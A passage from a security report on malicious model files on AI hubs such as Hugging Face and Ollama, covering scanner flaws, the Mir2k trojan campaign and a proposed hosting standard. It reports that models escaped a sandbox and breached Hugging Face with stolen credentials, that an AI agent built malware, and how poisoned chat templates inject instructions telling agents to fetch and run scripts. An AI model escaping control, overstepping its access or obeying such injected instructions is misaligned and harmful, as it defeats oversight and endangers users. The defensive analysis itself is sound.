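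Malicious files made up 11% of the main collection, but they are far rarer on a real hub. If SafePickle made equal numbers of both kinds of error, a score of about 90% would mean catching 71 of the 79 attacks, missing 8, and wrongly flagging 8 of the 648 harmless files, or 1.2%. At that rate, the 1.3 million pickle files that Hugging Face received in half a year would produce about 16,000 false alarms, or nearly 90 a day. Checking them at five minutes each would keep one person busy full time. A large hub could pay for that, but it could not safely delete every flagged file automatically.

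The method may also be weaker on large files. If a payload has four instructions and the model around it has 10,000, the payload accounts for 0.04% of the profile. A platform considering a learned detector should test it on long files with short payloads.

### Three flaws in PickleScan

On 2 December 2025 the software company JFrog disclosed three flaws in the scanner PickleScan that could let a malicious model pass as safe. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) rates them critical, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* gives each a severity of 9.3 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2025-10155 Detail*, the US government's entry for one of the three, lists versions up to and including 0.0.30 as affected. SC Media reported advice to update to version 0.0.31 immediately.

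Updating the scanner protects new uploads, but files that the old version labeled "safe" keep that label until the platform rescans them. Platforms should therefore record which scanner version produced each result and rescan older files after a serious fix, starting with the most downloaded. Adding a second scanner helps only if it uses a different detection method. Ohayon and colleagues point out that most pickle scanners only check imports, so a payload that uses an unlisted function may get past several of them.

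### Files that scanners skip

Scanners often have a size limit, which large model files may exceed. As of July 2026, Hugging Face's documentation stated that every file goes through ClamAV at each commit, and gave no size limit. On 29 November, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* ("Trojans in GGUF models on Hugging Face") that the documentation limits the virus scan to files under 2 GB. Hugging Face may have added the limit in between.

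The limit is plausible because ClamAV itself has one. In the forum thread *ClamAV*, a user who had hit its hard limit of 2 GB asked how Hugging Face scanned larger files. An auditor could upload a harmless 3 GB file and check its label. A missing label would be ambiguous because Hugging Face says it can mean that the scan is waiting, is running or has failed. Even an "ok" would be inconclusive, as the Skops files labelled "Safe" showed. Until Hugging Face clarifies the limit, users should assume that ClamAV has not scanned files above 2 GB.

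Other services are more open about what they don't scan. Cisco publishes a 50 MB limit for the antivirus scanner in Secure Access, its service for filtering companies' internet traffic. Secure Access blocks a download if the scan fails. According to Altinn's guide *Large Files*, a Norwegian public file-transfer service limits files to 2 GB by default because of its virus scan. To send larger files, senders must get approval, then turn off the scan for each transfer.

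A hub can't refuse everything over 2 GB, but it can show users what it skipped. For an invented repository, the result might look like this:

| Part of the repository | Size | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| config.json | 2 KB | No known malware found |
| Chat template in model.gguf | 6 KB | Differs from the original publisher's |
| Rest of model.gguf | 4.5 GB | Not scanned: too large |
| old_weights.bin | 300 MB | Scan failed |

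"Partly scanned" would be a more accurate label for this repository than a single "Safe" badge, which would be wrong. A company could set its software to reject any model labeled "Partly scanned".

### The Malspark case

The November 2026 scan that uncovered the Mir2k campaign showed that large model files can still be checked usefully. Düzgün, who ran it for the Malspark project, covered 3,273,389 repositories, of which 226,310 contained GGUF files. These held 2.56 petabytes of weights, or about 11 GB per repository. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) ("Malware in GGUF models on Hugging Face, using altered templates") reports that the scan requested only the beginning and end of each GGUF file. It parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them. After Düzgün manually excluded security tests and research samples, five malicious models from two publishers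 remained.

The publisher timdedid uploaded the same altered copy of Qwen3 1.7B to three repositories. When the user's message contained "What is", its chat template added a fake system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

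Mir2k, the other publisher, placed its trojan in two models, after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that loaders never read. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. The altered templates made the models begin every answer with the command that unpacks the trojan, but the command did nothing unless the user ran it.

| Date | What happened |
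|---|---|
| 21–22 November | timdedid publishes three models |
| 22 and 24 November | Mir2k publishes two models with clean templates |
| 26 November | Mir2k changes both templates, twice; Düzgün's scan finds all five models, with 1,502 downloads |
| 27 November | Düzgün publishes the findings; the models are still online, with 2,428 downloads |
| 28 November | The count reaches 2,807; Hugging Face has disabled all five |
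| 29 November | A copy of timdedid's model is still available on Ollama |

According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files. A GGUF file contains no pickle data for a pickle scanner to examine. Mir2k had compressed one copy of the trojan and added half a megabyte of filler after the other, which defeated scanners that read only the last few kilobytes of a file. Size may also have mattered, since the first Mir2k model was based on one with 9 billion parameters, which would take up more than 2 GB even at two bits per parameter.

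A simple structural check would have found the hidden program. A GGUF file lists the position and size of every block of weights, so a scanner can calculate where the file should end:

extra bytes = file size − (start of the weights + end of the last block, counted from that start)

A few bytes of padding are normal, but Mir2k's files had more than enough extra bytes to hold a program of 11.47 MB uncompressed, or a compressed copy of it. Safetensors loaders already reject files with unexplained bytes. Hubs could do the same for GGUF files, although Düzgün's laboratory tests found hiding places before the end of the file that this calculation would miss.

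Mir2k's late change shows why platforms should scan every revision. A platform that checked templates only at first upload would have approved both models. Hugging Face did scan each commit, but its scanners evidently didn't check for hidden instructions. Comparing each version with the previous one would help, because a changed template with unchanged weights is unusual enough to justify a review. Many models use identical templates, so a platform could hash each one and ask staff to read only the new ones.

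Scanners must also read the template in each downloadable file rather than the one shown on the model's page. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, which described poisoned templates in July 2025, warned that a repository can display a clean template while the download contains a different one.

#### Downloads are not infections

Nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected. Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the article explains that Hugging Face counts downloads. One person can download a model several times, and loading it was not enough to start either attack. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November had the trojan on disk but not the command to unpack it.

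The number of people affected could be higher than 2,428, which Faisal (2026) treats as an upper bound in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. The same article reports 2,807 downloads a day later, and the earlier figure leaves out Ollama. A company could also have downloaded a model once and passed it to a hundred employees.

#### The copy on Ollama

On 29 November Cornelißen requested the manifest of `timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber` from Ollama's registry without downloading the model. The model file's SHA-256 digest matched that of the malicious file on Hugging Face. The page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen does not mention whether anyone had reported the copy to Ollama, so the company may not have known about it.

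ThreatRoundup still listed the copy in its warning of 2 December but did not report whether it was available, so the copy's status after 29 November is unconfirmed. Anyone can check by requesting the manifest again, which is safer than trying to download the model.

### What a removal procedure needs

A platform needs a public reporting address that someone checks every day, including weekends, since Hugging Face removed the five models around a Saturday. Researchers should be able to report a file by its digest as well as by the model's name, so that when they find it on one hub, they can report it to the others without searching each site for copies.

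It also needs a deadline. The five models gained 926 downloads between the counts of 26 and 27 November, and 379 more by the next day's count. A platform can suspend downloads within hours of a credible report, then take a few days to examine the file and either restore or remove it. This would briefly delay an honest publisher, but leaving a malicious model available could expose hundreds of users' passwords.

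Hugging Face has acted faster in other cases. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that published a fake Llama model on 24 November to steal credentials. About five hours after the first upload, the same account returned under a new name with another malicious model, and the platform gave no warning about it. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories with names such as Qwen4-27B, apparently in preparation for models that people expected to be released. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Staff who receive a report should therefore check everything else the publisher has uploaded and watch for its return.

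#### Telling people who already have the file

Disabling a repository does not help people who have already downloaded it. If its page disappears, they may assume the publisher deleted it. The platform should leave a notice at the old address and email users whose downloads it recorded while they were logged in.

A vague warning could do harm. The notice for Mir2k would need to cover the early versions with clean templates, since they contain the trojan too. It would also need to tell people not to end the trojan's process, because Cornelißen reports that doing so crashes Windows. Telling people to delete the file immediately is not always good advice, because companies may need to keep it as evidence.

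Many people download models without an account, so the platform can't email them, but their loader could warn them. It would regularly fetch a list of blocked digests and check the models on the machine against it. Ollama already stores each layer under its digest, so its client could do this without reading the files again. Sending users the list is better than asking them to send in their digests, which would reveal which models they have.

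#### Blocking the file everywhere

Removing a malicious file from only one page leaves any other copies online. If a platform blocks the file's digest, it can find every identical copy it already hosts and refuse new ones, whatever name or account they use. All three of timdedid's Hugging Face repositories contained the same file, so blocking one digest would have covered all three.

Platforms could protect one another by sharing these digests. Hugging Face had disabled timdedid's file by 28 November, and Ollama could have looked up the digest that day. An entry might look like this:

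```json
{"sha256": "ALL_64_CHARACTERS",
 "reason": "hidden instruction in chat template",
 "evidence": "ADDRESS_OF_REPORT",
 "first_seen": "2026-11-26",
 "reported_by": "NAME",
 "status": "confirmed"}
```

The evidence field lets the receiving platform check the claim for itself. A wrong entry could remove an honest publisher's model from every participating hub, so the status field lets the reporter withdraw it.

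#### Handling false alarms

Publishers need a way to challenge a scan result. In the forum thread *Problems with automatic virus scanning using ClamAV*, a user whose data file Hugging Face had flagged said it was one piece of a larger file they had made. They asked how to rescan it and remove the warning. A platform should offer a rescan button, then a review by a person if the result doesn't change. The reviewer should be able to see which rule triggered the warning.

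If 98 of every 100 warnings are false alarms, users will also soon learn to ignore the real ones. Platforms can reduce this problem by reserving their strongest warning for files that a person has confirmed as malicious and labeling other flagged files as unreviewed. Harmless test exploits published by researchers need a separate label, because automatic removal would also remove samples that help people improve scanners.

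#### When a file changes slightly

Digest matching finds only exact copies, so an attacker who knows about the block can change one byte and upload the file again in minutes. Mir2k's digests would have changed even without an attempt to evade a block, because a GGUF file includes its template and each template change created a new file. Each of the two models had one clean version and two altered ones, so together they had at least six digests. A list with only the latest digest of each model would have missed four files that contained the same trojan.

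A platform can do better by computing separate digests for the template and for any bytes after the weights. A program hidden in those bytes would then still match even if its publisher rewrote the template. Blocking by a digest of the weights could also remove other people's copies of an honest model, because an attacker may have copied its weights unchanged.

Düzgün also published four YARA rules, which can recognise some altered versions. The rules are more likely than a digest to match an innocent file, so a platform could block digest matches automatically and have a person review rule matches, suspending downloads if the file is spreading quickly.

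## A minimum standard for model hosting

As of December 2026, there appears to be no recognised security standard specifically for sites that host AI models. The nearest equivalent covers package repositories such as PyPI and npm, which distribute Python and JavaScript code. The risk is much the same, because people run files that strangers have uploaded.

### What existing standards cover

*Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024) defines four levels of security for package repositories, from 0 (very little) to 3 (advanced). OpenSSF developed the principles with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. At level 1, a repository offers publishers a second login factor, lets users pin packages by digest and acts against lookalike names. At level 2, it requires the second factor for critical packages, such as the top 1% by downloads, and takes steps to detect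 malware. At level 3, it requires the second factor for every publisher and adds regular security reviews. Cable and Steindler want all repositories to work towards at least level 1, but describe level 3 as more aspirational, especially for small repositories.

Much of this also suits model hubs, but the principles are designed for packages that people download in order to run their code. They don't cover asking for consent, isolating code or preferring data-only formats. The only identity check is a confirmed email address. Level 2 stops strangers from reusing a deleted package's name and version together. This is too narrow for models because most people request a model by name alone, so a stranger could reuse a deleted model's name with a new version number without breaking the rule.

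The principles are also voluntary, as CISA (2024) makes clear, and the OpenSSF group behind them has no power to bind its members.

Newer AI standards deal with other parts of the problem. In May, the European standards body ETSI published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, it covers platforms that host AI applications in data centres, so it is better suited to cloud services that run models than to sites that distribute files. TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security* describes a broader ETSI standard with baseline requirements for AI models and systems. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is close to approving a similarly general text, *Security requirements for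 artificial intelligence systems*. OpenSSF (2026) highlights model signing and a white paper on securing development pipelines among its AI security work.

Government guidance on AI supply chains mostly addresses the organisations that buy or build AI systems. It advises them to choose formats that cannot run code, treat anything from the web as untrusted, and keep a register of approved model versions. This is good advice for downloaders, but it places no duty on the sites that supply the files.

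### What EU law requires of a site that only hosts models

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. Hosting software in an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it. The host becomes a distributor, with duties under the Act, only if it supplies the software commercially. A free community hub therefore has a good case for exemption, a hub that sells subscriptions alongside free downloads has a weaker one, and a cloud catalogue that charges customers to run the models has the weakest.

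The Act is more likely to affect a platform's download program than its website. Under the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, the Act covers a website only if the site supports a product's functions, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Ollama's client needs a registry to download models, so if the client counts as a commercial product, a regulator could argue that Ollama's own registry is part of it. No court appears to have tested this reading.

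Manufacturers have had to report under the Act since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

The EU's AI Act regulates the providers of general-purpose models, the companies that develop them and put them on the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a developer remains the provider after uploading a model to someone else's repository, and the law firm Freshfields reads the guidelines the same way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that providers of the riskiest models must ensure adequate cybersecurity. This duty does not pass to the hub.

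These duties usually don't apply to people who alter a model either. They become its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and rewriting a chat template uses almost none.

Neither Act requires a site that only hosts models to sandbox custom code, scan uploads or verify publishers. Two other EU laws come closer to requiring such measures. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content and to handle the reports in good time, but sets no deadline. The NIS2 directive imposes general security duties on medium-sized and large cloud providers, which may include services that run models.

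### The proposed minimum

The table lists nine requirements, each with a pass-or-fail test for platforms. Some come from Cable and Steindler's principles and others from the recommendations of Siddiq and colleagues, who call for default sandboxing, mandatory integrity and provenance checks, and stricter checks at upload. Requirements marked "Inferred" come from neither source but follow from attacks such as namespace reuse and the Mir2k campaign.

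| Requirement | The platform fails if | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers use a second login factor, and an upload token can be limited to one model | A new account can publish with a password alone, or a token limited to one model can change another | Cable and Steindler, levels 1 and 3 |
| Names of deleted accounts and models stay retired | A second tester can register a name that the first tester gave up | Cable and Steindler, level 2; extension to whole accounts inferred |
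| Each account displays what the platform has checked about its owner | The level is missing from the model's page or the API, or a lookalike domain earns an organisation badge | Inferred |
| Users get data-only formats by default, and custom code carries a label | The default download includes a pickle when a safetensors copy exists, or custom code has no label | Inferred |
| The platform scans every revision and shows what it covered | A revision with a test file still has a clean label after 24 hours, or an unscanned file appears clean | Malware detection: Cable and Steindler, level 2; the rest inferred |
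| A digest always leads to the same files, and the client checks digests and signatures | An old digest returns different files, or the client opens a signed model after a tester alters it or deletes the signature | Cable and Steindler, levels 1 and 2; Siddiq and colleagues; rule on deleted signatures inferred |
| Custom code runs only with consent to one exact revision, and in isolation | A later revision runs without new consent, or the code reaches a dummy secret or an outside server | Isolation: Siddiq and colleagues; consent rule inferred |
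| The platform removes malicious models within fixed deadlines | A reported test model or an identical copy is still available after 24 hours | Reporting channel: Cable and Steindler, level 2; deadlines inferred |
| The platform isolates its own processing of uploads and has outside security reviews | Code in an upload can reach the platform's credentials, or nobody independent has reviewed its security in the past year | Reviews: Cable and Steindler, level 3; the rest inferred |

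A tester needs the operator's written permission for any test that runs code on the platform's machines or imitates malware.

#### Accounts and names

The minimum standard requires a second factor from every publisher, whereas Cable and Steindler's level 2 requires one only for critical packages. The broader rule makes sense for models because a new model can become popular within hours, before a platform has classed it as critical. The minimum also includes tokens that work for only one model, because a second factor does not stop someone who steals an upload token.

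To test whether a platform retires account names, one tester should delete an account, and another should try to register its name immediately and again after a month. They should repeat the test after transferring a model to a new account, because a redirect can hide the change of owner. The original owner may reclaim the name after proving their identity.

Publishers can meet the identity requirement without revealing a name. An account labelled "unverified" meets it, as does a pseudonymous publisher with a consistent signing key. A platform fails if it gives a badge without explaining what it checked, or hides the information from programs that download models through the API.

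#### Formats, scans and digests

A tester can check the label for custom code by uploading a model whose configuration file points to a Python file with an ordinary name, such as `layers.py`. A platform that looks only for typical names, such as those beginning with "modeling_", will miss the file. The label should also appear beside any example code that switches on the trust flag. Siddiq and colleagues found that the examples on Hugging Face's model pages had no such warning.

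A basic scanner test needs only two harmless files. One is the EICAR file, a 68-character text that antivirus makers have agreed to treat as malware. The other is a pickle that calls exec to print a message. The tester publishes a clean model, then adds both files in a second revision to check whether the platform scans updates. This matters because Mir2k changed its templates after the first upload. Testers should vary the pickle so that a platform cannot pass by recognising one known sample.

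The scanner does not have to support every format. The page should show "not scanned" for files the scanner can't read and "pending" for files still in the queue.

A platform can remove malicious models and still keep digests permanent, because a digest may stop working as long as it never leads to different files. A request for a removed model's digest should return a notice explaining the removal.

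The minimum standard does not require every publisher to sign. But if a publisher has signed earlier versions, the client should refuse a new version that is unsigned or has a different signer.

#### Consent to one revision

Today's trust flags usually accept whatever code the publisher offers at that moment. A better setting would take the full commit hash of the code that the user has approved. In this example, the setting's name is invented:

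```py
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "account/model",
    allow_code_from="FULL_COMMIT_HASH")
```

Approving code by its hash also works for unattended scripts. If an attacker hijacks the publisher's account and changes the code, the hash no longer matches and the new code does not run. If the configuration points to Python files in a second repository, the user has to approve that repository's hash too. Built-in exemptions for favoured accounts, like those in ModelScope's library, do not meet this standard.

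A single setting for both would also end the confusion between pinning and trust.

The isolation test is based only on results, so an operator can use a container, a virtual machine or another method. Isolation must be on by default, but users may switch it off for a particular model.

#### Removal deadlines

After a credible report, the platform should suspend downloads within 24 hours and decide within seven days whether to restore or remove the model. Cable and Steindler's 90-day target, meant for flaws in the repository's own software, would be far too slow here because malicious models can gain hundreds of downloads in a day.

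A fast procedure invites false reports from rivals or pranksters. A report should therefore count as credible only if it includes the file's digest and evidence that staff can check, such as the line of a template that contains a hidden instruction. A tester can check the procedure by agreeing on a harmless sample with a senior manager, then reporting it on a Saturday without warning the staff who handle reports. Uploading an identical copy under a second account shows whether the platform blocks the file or only the page.

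### Why the platform's own security belongs in the minimum

According to Hugging Face, the malicious dataset behind the July 2026 intrusion into its systems ran code both through a dataset loader that accepted remote code and through a template hidden in a configuration file. These closely resemble the features that endanger people who download models. The intruder then collected cloud credentials and moved deeper into the company's systems over a weekend.

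OpenAI later said that the intruder was a group of its own models, which had escaped from a sandbox during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that no human directed the attack, which used a previously unknown flaw and stolen credentials.

Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no tampering with public models. An intruder with permission to change stored models could do much more harm by replacing a model's files, displayed digest and scan result together while leaving the publisher's badge in place. Users would notice only if they had saved the old digest or checked a signature against an identity they had learned elsewhere.

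A platform that scans or converts more uploads also opens more hostile files, so the other requirements make this protection more urgent. The machines that scan or convert uploads should hold no credentials for anything else. After the breach, Hugging Face closed both routes, tightened control over what its clusters would run, and arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day. An auditor can ask for evidence of each of these measures, including the date of the last weekend drill.

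### Adapting the minimum to different platforms

| | Sites that distribute files | Registries with their own local program | Services that run models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Test the platform's client and the example code on model pages | Ask before using an unfamiliar registry; show changes to the template | Ask the customer to approve the revision before deployment |
| Isolation | The client isolates custom code | The program isolates any code that comes with a model | Separate customers from one another; block outbound traffic and withhold credentials by default |
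| Digests | Users can request an exact revision | The client also rejects malformed digests | The service runs a stored copy of the approved revision |
| Removal | Leave a notice and block identical files | Also warn users through the local program | Also warn customers whose endpoints are running the model |

A hosting site that doesn't provide its own client can't isolate code on a user's machine. It should still fail the standard if its model pages recommend a loader that runs the code without isolation, because most visitors will copy the example they see. PyTorch Hub needs separate assessments of GitHub, which controls the accounts and files, and PyTorch, which controls the loader.

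A local registry that accepts only GGUF files may have no Python code to isolate. Its main risks are the chat template and the program that opens the file. Ollama has had repeated problems with digest strings, so clients should be tested to confirm that they refuse a path sent by a registry in place of a digest. By default, the local server should also accept connections only from its own machine.

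On a service that runs models, a customer's consent gives less protection, because the model they approve could also harm other people. The service must isolate malicious code even if every customer clicks "accept".

### Useful additions that can wait

Some good safeguards are too demanding or too dependent on other organisations to belong in a minimum standard. Passkeys, for example, resist phishing better than six-digit codes, but a code is still much better than a password alone. A public log of uploads would help researchers spot strange behaviour if someone watches it. Shared lists of malicious digests require several platforms to agree on a format and a way to correct mistakes.

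Running every upload in a sandbox can also wait. It would take a modest amount of computing power, but isolating models when they are loaded protects users better. Siddiq and colleagues also suggest showing users a summary of a model's risks when they load it, which would help once the basic labels exist.

The standard could also include having an open model ready for analysing attacks. When Hugging Face staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the breach of their platform, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests, so they used an open model on their own machines.

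### Objections

Cost is a fair concern for small hosts, but several of the requirements take little money or time. OpenSSF acknowledged the concern when it announced its principles, noting in an article republished by Vulners that non-profit organisations run many repositories. The non-profit foundation that runs PyPI has required two-factor authentication since January 2024. ClamAV and PickleScan are free, and blocking the reuse of a retired name takes one database entry. Checking a reporting address twice a day, for ten minutes each time, takes about 120 hours a year, which two or three volunteers could share.

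Isolation and outside reviews cost more. A small host can avoid much of the cost of isolation by accepting only data formats, which leaves no custom code to isolate and no pickle files to scan. Loader developers could also build isolation once for every hub to use. For reviews, a small host could share a reviewer with similar projects or seek a grant. Exempting small hosts entirely would be a mistake, because attackers could move to the platforms with the fewest checks.

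The minimum standard allows custom code, but researchers may still object to its rules because new designs need such code and change often. Siddiq and colleagues found that some developers already copy repositories, edit model files by hand or patch libraries to avoid the trust flag. If the rules become too annoying, researchers may email each other code, with no scan or version history. The minimum therefore lets a researcher publish immediately and lets users run the code after approving one revision. Someone who develops a model on their own machine needs no consent prompt for their own files.

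Frequent updates would still be a nuisance for close collaborators, who would have to approve each new hash. A client could reduce the work by showing only the changed lines. The lasting solution, which many developers in the study wanted, is for a library such as Transformers to adopt the model's code.

False confidence is harder to deal with. A platform could pass all nine tests and still host a model trained to write insecure programs. People may also take more risks when they see a reassuring label, as they did with Keras's safe_mode setting. Instead of awarding a single "meets the minimum" badge, operators should publish the result of each test with its date, and state beside it that the tests don't cover a model's behaviour.

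The last objection is that few companies supply scanners, so an attack that one scanner misses can get through on several platforms. Google's Model Garden relies on Hugging Face's scans for many models, and Hugging Face relies partly on outside vendors such as JFrog. Vendors' software can also have flaws. Willison (2026), a software developer, reports that OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's Artifactory, a program for storing and relaying software packages. JFrog's release notes for the repaired version list eight flaws.

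These companies also do valuable work. JFrog found the three serious flaws in PickleScan, and few hubs could afford a comparable research team. The minimum limits platforms' dependence on these companies by including protections that work without detecting an attack, such as data-only formats, user consent limited to one revision, and isolation. It also doesn't name a vendor, so a platform can change scanners and repeat the same tests.

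### Who could enforce it

Changes to client software would have the fastest effect. A few loaders open models from many hubs, so a safer default in one of them protects users even when a hub does nothing. PyTorch 2.6, for example, turned on weights_only by default. But developers hesitate to make changes that break existing programs, and PyTorch's safer trust_repo default arrived three years later than planned. Safer defaults also don't help people who don't update, and they can't make a hub respond to reports or retire old names.

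Large customers can demand those things in their contracts. The European Union expressly allows any organisation to set stricter security requirements for its purchases than those in the Cyber Resilience Act. A hospital group could, for example, buy only from cloud catalogues that in the past six months have passed the tests on names, digests and removal. Such demands would put little pressure on Civitai or other sites whose users are mainly hobbyists.

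The Act may strengthen this pressure from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to take care when they build third-party components into their products, including non-commercial free software. They may need to check a component's update history, look for known flaws or run their own tests. If regulators treat downloaded models as components, manufacturers will prefer hubs that supply digests, scan results and clear version histories.

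Voluntary adoption requires little from governments, and CISA has worked with package repositories to encourage it. But outsiders can't hold a platform to its own policy. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down a model marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones online. According to Stokel-Walker, the company did not respond when asked why. That case concerned what a model could help people do, not malware in its files, but a platform could apply a voluntary malware policy just as unevenly.

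Law can bind platforms that ignore customers and critics, but it is slow. For example, the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties start more than three years after its adoption. A national law may be hard to enforce against a hub abroad, and detailed technical rules could be out of date before they take effect.

It is best to build digest checks, consent and isolation into the loaders, and to use contracts to obtain identity levels, scan coverage and security reviews. Legislators could concentrate on rules on retired names and removal deadlines, which protect people who have no contract with the platform. An inspector can test compliance with both from outside the platform, using two accounts and a harmless file.
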